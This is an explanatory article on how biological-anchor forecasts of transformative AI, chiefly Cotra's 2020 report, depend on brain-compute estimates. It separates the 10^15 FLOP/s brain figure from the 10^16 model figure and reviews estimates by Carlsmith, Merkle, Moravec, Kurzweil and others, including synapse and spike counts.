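# The 10^16 FLOP/s brain-compute assumption and how far biological-anchor AI forecasts depend on it

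## The brain figure and the forecast built on it

A biological-anchor forecast uses facts about brains to estimate when very powerful artificial intelligence will arrive. The forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain performs, uses that to estimate how much computation it would take to produce a machine of comparable ability, and then estimates when somebody could afford it. Most later discussion centres on *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI. It took its brain estimate from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, and reached a median date of about 2050. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, judged in 2022 that Cotra's draft had probably had a major influence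 on the views of AI safety researchers.

Cotra's report uses 10^15 FLOP/s as the computing power of the human brain, but people who cite the forecast often give the figure as 10^16. Both numbers underlie the calculation, and explaining why requires a few terms.

### Operations, rates and training runs

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, that is, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for ten seconds performs 10^16 FLOP. The two units are easy to confuse because they look so similar, but the quantities they measure in a forecast may differ by twenty powers of ten.

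Because the quantities are so large and uncertain, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, the gap between 10^15 and 10^16, and two are a factor of a hundred. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety research podcast, Cotra said her estimate of the computation needed to produce a transformative AI spans about 22 OOMs. A factor of ten may seem small by comparison.

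Current AI systems are neural networks. A network multiplies its input by many stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the products, and repeats the same arithmetic on the sums until it produces an output. The parameters start as random values, and training adjusts them. A training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and goes on to the next example. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's work for lay readers, illustrates this with a network that learns to tell dogs from cats from a million labelled photographs.

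Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it. Each new input requires one pass through the network, which Cotra estimates at between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for typical networks. Training requires an enormous number of passes, plus the arithmetic for adjusting the parameters after them. It is therefore natural to measure the computation for running a model as a rate, in FLOP/s, and the computation for training it as a total, in FLOP. Cotra treats AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft, as the training run that used the most computation in 2019, with a total of about 10^23 FLOP. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to do this.

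A brain runs at a fixed speed, but the same neural network can process text faster on more chips, which raises its FLOP/s without making it more capable. Comparing its FLOP/s with the brain's would therefore reflect the chips more than the model. To correct for this, Cotra uses the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. For example, a typical person reads three or four words of non-technical prose per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that ran on a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but processed 3,000 to 4,000 words per second would use about as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain uses in one second.

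Subjective seconds also measure a model's experience during training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra converts at human reading speed into about 100 billion subjective seconds, or some 3,000 years of reading. The unit is somewhat imprecise because human speed depends on the task. People speak about two and a half words per second and type little more than one, while a fighter pilot can react within a tenth of a second. Cotra allows for anything from one pass through the network every ten seconds to ten passes per second.

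### What Cotra set out to estimate

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power are older than Cotra's report. In the interview with Filan, she traced them to the 1990s and to writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, who estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Those forecasts tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks these dates were too early because the forecasts included the cost of a machine that could run a brain-like program but left out the cost of finding that program through training. Her main aim in the report is to estimate the cost of training.

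Cotra forecasts when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI with at least as great an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution had. To make this measurable, she defines it as AI that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25. The definition doesn't specify how the AI would work internally, or whether it would be one system or thousands. To estimate the cost, however, Cotra assumes a single trained model that would have this effect if many copies of it were at work. She then asks in which year the computation to train such a model becomes affordable.

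That year is a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, and it could be too late or too early. Many specialised systems might transform the economy before anyone can afford the one big training run, which would make the year too late. It would be too early if the computation became affordable while the training data, or the simulated environments the model needs to train in, were still missing. Cotra gives both reasons and considers these errors considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty within the calculation.

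Cotra first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Fixing the methods at that date avoids counting later improvements twice. She then estimates how much computation a project could buy in each year from 2025 to 2100, based on three trends. As Epoch AI reports them, better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the probability that the computation a project could buy has by then overtaken the amount required.

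The trends in the second half are at least based on data. For the first half, no transformative model existed to measure, so Cotra turned to the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence.

### Six anchors and a median

The computation that "trained" the human brain could include only one person's learning or the whole history of animal life, and the totals differ by about seventeen orders of magnitude. Cotra therefore used six hypotheses, which she calls anchors, and gave each a weight.

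Under the lifetime anchor, training a model takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upward because present methods are inefficient. Under the evolution anchor, it takes about as much as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared. Under the genome anchor, the model uses roughly as much computing power as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

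The other three, the neural network anchors, also start from a model with roughly the brain's computing power, but give it as many parameters as a present-day network of that power would have. They differ in effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A language model's prediction of the next word can be scored immediately, a StarCraft player's performance after a ten-minute game, and an animal's success under natural selection only after years, when it has or has not reproduced. The short-horizon anchor covers lengths from one subjective second to about 17 minutes, the medium-horizon anchor from there to about a week and a half, and the long-horizon anchor from there to about 32 years.

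(Counts of the anchors vary between summaries, because some writers treat these last three as one.)

Cotra put 90% of her weight on the six anchors together. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of them are too low, in which case she assumes that no transformative AI arrives this century. Together these gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, but she stated her median as 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. Karnofsky reads the same forecast slightly differently, as more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055, though a three-year difference is small in a forecast this wide. He also explains that the date was decades away because, in 2020, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where each attempt takes days or months would have cost something like a million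 trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

Each number here is the centre of a broad probability distribution. Cotra released the report as four online documents, said it was a work in progress and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its key graphs on social media. Quoting "10^16 FLOP/s" without the sentence that explains it also shares the report in this way.

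### Which quantity is 10^16

In Part 3, Cotra recalls that her distribution for the computation a transformative model would need centres on about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. This is "1 OOM larger than my central estimate for brain FLOP/s", which is therefore 10^15. She gave the same account in the interview a year later. She reached 10^15 for the brain by assuming roughly one operation per synapse per second, and said the model would need ten times as much mainly because things people design tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature.

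The brain figure is the FLOP/s that would suffice to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. The model figure is the FLOP per subjective second that Cotra expects a transformative AI model to need. The first is a claim about a biological organ, and the second is about a piece of engineering that nobody had built. When a model runs at human speed, one subjective second lasts one second, so the two figures can be compared directly despite their different units.

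Loose wording in the sources has probably encouraged the mistaken belief that the brain itself runs at 10^16 FLOP/s. When Cotra introduces the neural network anchors, she gives the model "roughly as many FLOP / subj sec" as a human brain, but in the next paragraph she sets its requirement at 10^16. She means that she starts from the brain's figure and adjusts it upward tenfold. Epoch AI describes these anchors in nearly the same words but omits the factor of ten. Karnofsky states the factor, but he also writes of the expense of training "a human-brain-sized model" when the model he has priced is ten times larger.

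The report also gives 10^16 as the approximate number of seconds since the first neurons evolved, about 600 million years ago. This figure is unrelated to computing power.

| Quantity | Central value | Anchors that start from it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain figure | 10^15 FLOP/s | Lifetime |
| Model figure | 10^16 FLOP per subjective second | Genome; neural network with short, medium and long horizon |
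| Time since the first neurons | 10^16 seconds | Evolution |

Only the lifetime anchor uses the brain figure unchanged. The genome and neural network anchors multiply it by ten, and the evolution anchor doesn't use the human figure. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode worm, running at about 10^4 FLOP/s. This fits a little awkwardly with her remark to Filan that the brain figure "features in every single one" of the anchors, but the remark holds if it refers to the method behind the figure. The worm has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumes roughly one operation per synapse per second, the same rate that gives 10^15 for a human. If that rate is wrong, the evolution anchor changes along with the others, but it would not change if human neurons turned out to do extra computation that a worm's do not.

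Confusing the two figures also leads to mistakes about what would count as evidence. Suppose neuroscientists established that matching the brain takes 10^16 FLOP/s. Someone who believed that Cotra had already assumed this would think it confirmed her forecast. In fact, it would raise the brain figure tenfold and, if the adjustment stayed the same, raise the model figure to 10^17. If a model running at 10^15 FLOP per subjective second transformed the economy, that would be strong evidence against the model figure, but the brain figure could still be right, since the error might lie entirely in the adjustment. A factor of ten matters here despite the 22 orders of magnitude, because a larger model needs both more compute per example and more examples. Cotra estimates that changing the model figure by one order of magnitude changes training compute by about two.

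## What it means to rate a brain in FLOP/s

Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses, and each spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Because neurons don't perform floating-point operations, rating a brain in FLOP/s means comparing it with a computer, and there is no number until someone specifies what the computer has to do. When Carlsmith began his study for Open Philanthropy, he thought there might be an agreed way to understand such ratings, but he came to doubt it. He concluded that people were using several different concepts and could easily slip from one to another.

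A FLOP/s figure for the brain can have four meanings that matter for the forecasts. A *sufficient* rate, such as Cotra's brain figure, is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. The *minimum* rate is the lowest that would match it with the best possible software. The *simulation* rate is the rate needed to reproduce the brain's biology at a chosen level of detail, such as whole neurons or single molecules. Finally, people sometimes mean the number of operations the brain *actually performs* each second, as if the brain had a specified rate like a computer chip.

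### The same definitions applied to a calculator

These definitions are easier to compare when applied to a pocket calculator, because engineers fully understand how it works. Suppose a calculator multiplies two whole numbers between 0 and 255 once per second. Its chip does this with transistors, which are small electrical switches. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy cites an estimate of about 3,000 transistors for a digital circuit that multiplies numbers of this size.

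A computer that does the same sums needs one multiplication per second, so 1 FLOP/s is sufficient. Simulating the circuit with a single FLOP per transistor takes 3,000 FLOP/s. A more faithful simulation would recalculate the voltages many times while the signal crosses the circuit. At ten FLOP per transistor for each of a hundred time steps (round numbers, for illustration), it would need three million FLOP/s. The same calculator's rating has risen by more than six orders of magnitude. Three million FLOP/s is also sufficient, since the simulation gets the sums right, but it is far more than the sums require.

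The minimum could be lower than 1 FLOP/s. There are only 65,536 pairs of numbers in this range, so a program could store every product and look up the answer without multiplying anything. Carlsmith sets such cases aside by assuming that the computer has enough memory but not an unrealistic abundance of it, which makes the minimum depend on how much memory is realistic. For more complex tasks, the minimum is harder to establish, because you would have to show that no program could do the task with fewer FLOP/s, and you can't learn that by taking the calculator apart.

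Even for a designed machine like the calculator, the number of operations it performs depends on the level of description, although a designer decided that a multiplication would count as one. Carlsmith considers what a computer must reproduce to play the video game Donkey Kong the way a MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, does. It might need to reproduce each transistor, or only the logic gates, which consist of a few transistors each, or it might be able to use a different adding circuit that gives the same sums. He finds no single answer, because a full description of how the chip works includes all these levels at once.

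A brain has no designer who could explain how it processes information, and we might not be able to work this out even with complete access to the tissue. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscientific methods on a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. Carlsmith reports that they found structure in the data but no meaningful description of how the chip organises its processing.

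One way to test a proposed definition is to apply it to a computer with a known rating and check whether it gives that rating. Carlsmith credits this test to Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The V100, a graphics processor widely used for AI when Carlsmith wrote, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. Simulating its transistors would take vastly more, so defining a system's rating as the FLOP/s needed to simulate it fails the test. The FLOP/s needed to simulate a brain in great detail may exceed the brain's useful computing power by a similarly large factor, though nobody knows how large.

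### Why Carlsmith gives no minimum

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a shorter account of his study, asks which FLOP/s budgets would be sufficient to perform any cognitive task that the brain can perform. He defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour. The computer need not be conscious or work anything like a brain.

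He explains the limits of this approach with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If the river already has a brick bridge, you can count its bricks. If the existing bridge is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. You might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you would not know the minimum number, because you have studied one bridge and not the theory of efficient bridges.

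Similarly, if a model of the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and performs the brain's tasks, the minimum needed for those tasks is at most 10^15 and might be a thousand times lower. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10%. Both statements only bound the minimum from above. Christiano expected that for some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources, which would put a sufficient rate based on the brain near the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

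The minimum might not help a forecaster much anyway. Carlsmith describes it as the rate at which superintelligent aliens could do the job if restricted to our computers. Human engineers have to find the software with the methods they have, so he also lists the FLOP/s needed by a system that training and engineering could realistically produce. The figure in Cotra's model is closer to this concept than to any of the others.

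An AI system with human abilities at 10^13 FLOP/s would not refute Carlsmith's claim about 10^15, but it would show that less compute is enough.

### Merkle and Moravec

Carlsmith was careful about the distinction partly because earlier writers often weren't. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle remarked that neither of the usual computer ratings, millions of instructions or millions of FLOP per second, seemed quite appropriate for a brain, and he tried three other units.

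The largest number came from counting synapses. Merkle took 10^15 synapses, each receiving about ten impulses per second, and got 10^16 synapse operations per second. This is an early source of the 10^16 figure for the brain itself, though Merkle was counting synapse operations rather than FLOP.

Merkle also calculated how many signals the brain's energy supply could power. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. He treated each stretch of fibre between gaps as a capacitor that discharges and recharges as the spike passes, using 5 × 10^-15 joules each time. The brain uses about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for useful computation, enough for at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

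He needed the average distance between synapses to convert jumps into synapse operations, but textbooks don't normally give it. He reasoned that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds. At a millisecond per synapse, a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time, and he estimated that it travels perhaps 100 millimetres. That gives one synapse per millimetre, so a jump counts as about one synapse operation.

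Merkle's other estimate came from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain. The signal in each fibre represents roughly the difference between the light at the centre of a small patch and the light around it. He assumed that a computer could calculate each difference with 100 additions and would have to do so 100 times per second, which gives 10^10 additions per second for the whole retina. He estimated that the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, which gives 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second for the brain.

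The synapse and energy figures are counts of events in the tissue, with each event treated as an operation the brain performs. The retina figure is a count of steps in an artificial method of doing the retina's job, so it is an estimate of a sufficient rate. Merkle noticed that the units differed. An addition seemed to him "intuitively more powerful" than a synapse operation, so he wasn't surprised that the brain performed fewer of them. But he combined all three estimates into a single range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, and a reader who sees only the range can't tell that half its width comes from the change of unit.

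Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, settled on the retina method. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his first estimate, written up in 1974, was about 10^12 operations per second and came from comparing switching events in the brain with switching in computer circuits. For his book *Mind Children* (1988) he asked instead what it would take to detect edges and motion as the retina does. He put this at 10^9 operations per second and scaled it up by the number of neurons, to 10^13 for the brain. Ten years later he scaled by volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. (Carlsmith lists 10^14 under the 1988 book, but by Moravec's own account it belongs to the later one, *Robot*.)

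*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of that later book, rates brains by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior". Taken literally, that means the minimum computing power, but Moravec's calculation estimates a sufficient rate, and only for the functions he included. He observed that robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina makes a million such detections ten times per second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions per second, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. The vision programs show that 100 instructions are enough for each detection, but fewer might also work.

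Moravec checked his estimate against chess. In Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he rated Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as equivalent to a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two players evenly matched, consistent with his estimate. The check is weak because he had no independent evidence for that efficiency, and a third or a three-hundredth would have been about as plausible.

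### Kurzweil's range and the levels of emulation

Ray Kurzweil is another source of 10^16 for the brain itself. According to the literature review in Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second in 1999 and got 2 × 10^16. This is close to Merkle's figure partly by luck, because Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many synapses and twenty times the rate. His 2005 book gives a similar count, about 10^16 synaptic transactions per second.

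The same 2005 book also contains much lower and much higher estimates. Kurzweil derived 10^14 calculations per second from work on how the auditory system locates sounds. He got 10^15 by taking a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which ran 10,000 neurons on about 10^8 calculations per second, and extending it to the whole brain. Both are estimates of what it takes to reproduce the function of brain tissue. He also gave an upper bound of 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to capture an individual's personality, allowing a thousand calculations for each spike that reaches a synapse. His estimates span five orders of magnitude, mostly because they differ in what the computer has to reproduce.

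In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for whole brain emulation, a proposal to scan a brain and run a copy of it as software. They made the choice of detail explicit by giving a separate estimate for each level at which one might copy the brain. For most levels, the estimate is the number of things the simulation tracks, times the FLOP needed to update each one, times the number of updates per second.

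| Level of detail | What the simulation tracks | Updates per second | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Chemistry of each part (metabolome) | 10^18 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

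The table's estimates for the brain span 28 orders of magnitude. The figures are rough, and Open Philanthropy's report notes that the total for spiking neurons doesn't fit the method, which should give 10^19 at ten FLOP per connection. Sandberg and Bostrom reported an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, where the consensus appeared to be that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. Carlsmith suspects that the selection of attendees influenced this result. Someone trying to emulate a brain has good reason to err towards more detail, since nobody knows which parts of the biology can be left out. But someone who only wants to reproduce the brain's abilities doesn't need to simulate details that don't affect them.

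Compute estimates vary widely even for molecular simulation. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated in 2018 that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, more than thirteen orders of magnitude below the last row of the table.

### How much of the disagreement is about brains

The retina offers a cleaner comparison because people have rated the same tissue in two ways. Moravec estimated 10^9 calculations per second, based on what edge and motion detection require. More recently, researchers have built neural networks that predict when the retina's output cells will fire. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is that these networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover the whole retina. Some of the gap exists because Moravec left out other things the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in lighting. The networks may also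 be larger than they need to be. But Carlsmith thinks part of the gap may come from Moravec's focus on high-level tasks rather than exact patterns of spikes.

Differences in meaning explain only part of the variation between estimates. Many writers besides Merkle and Kurzweil have multiplied synapses by firing rates, and Carlsmith's review for Open Philanthropy finds totals from about 10^12 to 10^17. He attributes this range mainly to different synapse counts and firing rates, but the choice of units also matters. In 1996, Robert Freitas assumed 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times per second, which makes 10^14 signals per second. He counted each signal as one bit and divided by 64, because supercomputers handled 64-bit numbers, and got about 10^12 FLOP/s. In 1998, Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, firing 100 times per second. He counted each signal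 as five bits and each bit as an operation, and got about 10^17.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 500 in their biological assumptions and by another factor of 320 in how they convert signals into operations. So nearly half of the gap between them, in orders of magnitude, comes from the method of counting operations rather than from assumptions about the brain.

These estimates also provide little support for one another where they agree. Carlsmith notes that they share a method, so if counting spikes at synapses is the wrong way to measure a brain, none of them is a good guide.

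### A date based on running costs

Most of the early estimators wanted to know when machines would catch up with the brain. After reading Merkle's paper, Thomas Donaldson wrote in June 1989 that he might find reasons to doubt its estimate by a factor of ten, but he considered that "trivia" and asked what the estimate's significance was. Merkle (1989) replied that the most important implication was that hardware able to far outperform the brain would exist in the not-too-distant future. In his article he mentioned an IBM machine, due in 1991, that would run at 10^12 FLOP/s, and conceded in passing that the software remained a major challenge.

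Moravec recalls predicting in *Mind Children* (1988) that a $10,000 computer would reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030, and in *Robot* that a $1,000 machine would reach 10^14 by about 2030. In his 1998 article, he expected cheap machines to have hardware that could match the human brain in the 2020s. The 1988 prediction turned out rather well. In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and ran at up to 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times the predicted speed if one counts a FLOP as an operation. Ten V100s would have reached Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000.

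People who owned those chips in 2020 still had no program with human abilities to run on them. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that software was a separate problem. Moravec thought computer power set the pace, and in the 1970s he had imagined evolving the algorithms on a growing computer. Kurzweil devoted a chapter to the question. But their dates left out the computation needed to find the program, which can be enormous. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy gives the example of ResNet-152, which takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

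The omission is easier to defend for whole brain emulation, where the program would come from scanning a brain and would need no training. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run the emulation. For spiking neurons, this was 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, and 2042 if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers. They thought exact numbers were unnecessary, because a tenfold error in the simulation's complexity would move the date by only about five years.

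For a forecast based on the compute needed to run a model, Donaldson was nearly right to call a factor of ten trivial. The same error matters more in a forecast like Cotra's, because training compute grows more than proportionally with the model's FLOP/s.

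## Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith's main estimate, like Merkle's and Bostrom's, comes from counting spikes at synapses, which he calls the mechanistic method. It gave him a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Cotra's 10^15 comes from a simple version of the same calculation.

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith defends counting only signals. He argues that the proteins, genes and chemical reactions inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones could therefore replace the cell, however much of the interior it leaves out. Replacing every relevant cell this way would produce a model that performs the brain's tasks.

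### What happens when a neuron fires

A neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites, which receive most of its input, and a long fibre called the axon, which carries its output. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms (ions) different on the two sides, which creates a voltage of about −70 millivolts. If incoming signals raise this voltage to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage spikes for about a millisecond.

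The spike travels down the axon to its many endings. Each ending forms a synapse with another neuron, usually on one of its dendrites, across a narrow gap. When the spike arrives, the ending can release molecules called neurotransmitters. These cross the gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, which nudges its voltage up or down. The average size of the nudge is the synapse's weight. Experience changes these weights, much as training changes the parameters of an artificial network.

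Carlsmith estimates the compute needed to reproduce this signalling by multiplying the number of synapses in the brain, the number of spikes that reach each synapse per second, and the FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of one spike.

### Three uncertain factors

In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, which Carlsmith rounds to 100 billion. Synapses are harder to count because they begin to decay shortly after death and, at 200 to 500 nanometres across, are visible only with an electron microscope. Most estimates Carlsmith found give the average neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the total at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, towards the low end of that range.

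The firing rate is at least as uncertain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several early estimators took 100 as the average. Recordings from living brains mostly give rates between 0.01 and 10 per second. Even these may overstate the average, because an electrode tends to pick up neurons that fire often and miss those that rarely fire. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

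Carlsmith gives most weight to evidence from energy use. Every spike uses energy, and the brain's supply is limited. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that neurons in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, had enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second. Even with assumptions that all tended to understate the energy per spike, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would take more than the whole body does. AI Impacts used several kinds of evidence to estimate 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith finds that reasonable but uses 0.1 to 1, partly because he regards 0.94 as an overestimate and partly because he works in whole orders of magnitude. An upper limit of 2 would only double his highest total, but the experts he consulted tended to use averages of 1 to 10, and at 10 the total would rise tenfold.

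The simplest estimate is one FLOP per spike, because when a spike arrives, the model just adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. An artificial neuron uses two operations per input because it multiplies the input by a weight before adding it, but a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the model needs no multiplication. The addition doesn't need to be very precise either. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

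At real synapses, a spike releases neurotransmitter only some of the time, with a probability that ranges from below 10% to above 90% across synapses. Christiano thought a computer could imitate this randomness with little computation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways. The channels in the receiving neuron also open and close gradually, so a spike's effect rises and falls over time. In 2010, Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP per spike to reproduce this change over time. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's estimate and leaves some room for whatever else a simple model misses.

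| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The last factor accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between the totals. Better counts of synapses and spikes would narrow the range, but they wouldn't show how much of a synapse's behaviour a model has to include.

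Cotra's figure lies in the middle of this range. In the interview with Filan, she said that a synapse fires about once per second and performs one to ten FLOP each time. At one FLOP per spike, this gives 10^15 FLOP/s only if the brain has 10^15 synapses, so the synapse count and the firing rate both have to be at the top of Carlsmith's range. With 10^14 synapses, reaching 10^15 FLOP/s takes ten FLOP per spike. The estimate would be lower if synapses fire less often, or higher if they are more complicated.

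All of these totals also assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before any further detail is added. Carlsmith considers this unnecessary in a simple model, where nothing changes at a synapse until a spike arrives. He regards the wasted multiplications by zero that computer chips often perform as an engineering problem rather than a fact about brains.

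### The cost of deciding to fire

A neuron combines the nudges from its synapses and either fires or doesn't, a step Carlsmith calls the firing decision. Cotra left it out of her central estimate because there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. Whatever happens inside a neuron would therefore dominate the total only if it cost more than a thousand times as much as what happens at a synapse. (If the brain has 10^15 synapses and 10^11 neurons, the ratio is really ten thousand, which helps her argument a little.)

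The margin is smaller than it looks, however. A typical synapse receives a spike about once per second, but a neuron's voltage changes continuously, and a model may have to check it every millisecond. That would mean a thousand checks for every spike at a synapse, which would reduce the margin by a factor of a thousand even if each check took only one FLOP.

The computation needed for each check depends on the model. Artificial networks often use a rectifier, which passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model uses a set of equations to track the flow of different ions through the membrane. Eugene Izhikevich proposed a two-equation model that can reproduce many of the same firing patterns, such as firing that gradually slows under constant input. Carlsmith took the compute figures for the last two models from a comparison Izhikevich published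 in 2004.

| Model of the firing decision | FLOP per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |

A total of 10^15 FLOP/s allows 10,000 FLOP/s for each neuron and its synapses. Izhikevich's model would use 13,000 just to determine when the neuron fires. Cotra's argument therefore holds comfortably for a rectifier, is roughly borderline for Izhikevich's model, and fails by a factor of about a hundred for Hodgkin–Huxley. The computation required might fall if, as Christiano suggested, a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a stretch of time and then compute all its output spikes at once.

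Carlsmith thinks running a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the brain's tasks require. Simpler models have had some success at predicting when neurons fire. In one review he cites, they predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish, so the tests didn't cover anything the dendrites do.

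Evidence also comes from a circuit with a fairly clear job, the roughly 30 neurons that produce the rhythms controlling the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced very similar rhythms. A model that only has to reproduce the rhythm therefore doesn't need to copy the biology exactly. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological details also help the circuit move smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't reproduce.

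### Learning

So far the calculation treats synaptic weights as fixed, but people can learn new tasks, so an estimate that covers everything the brain can do has to include learning. Some changes to synapses are too rare to matter much. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit, appear or disappear over two weeks. Even if each such event took a great deal of computation, the total would be small compared with the computation needed for 10^14 spikes per second. Synaptic weights can change much faster, sometimes within a fraction of a second.

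Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, so in the Open Philanthropy report Carlsmith looked at how much computation the known ones would take. A Hebbian rule strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes perhaps three to five FLOP per update. The methods that train most artificial networks send a correction backwards through the network. This takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, so it roughly doubles the total. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gave each synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds, so new learning is less likely to overwrite old memories. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is that this multiplies the computation by 2 to 30.

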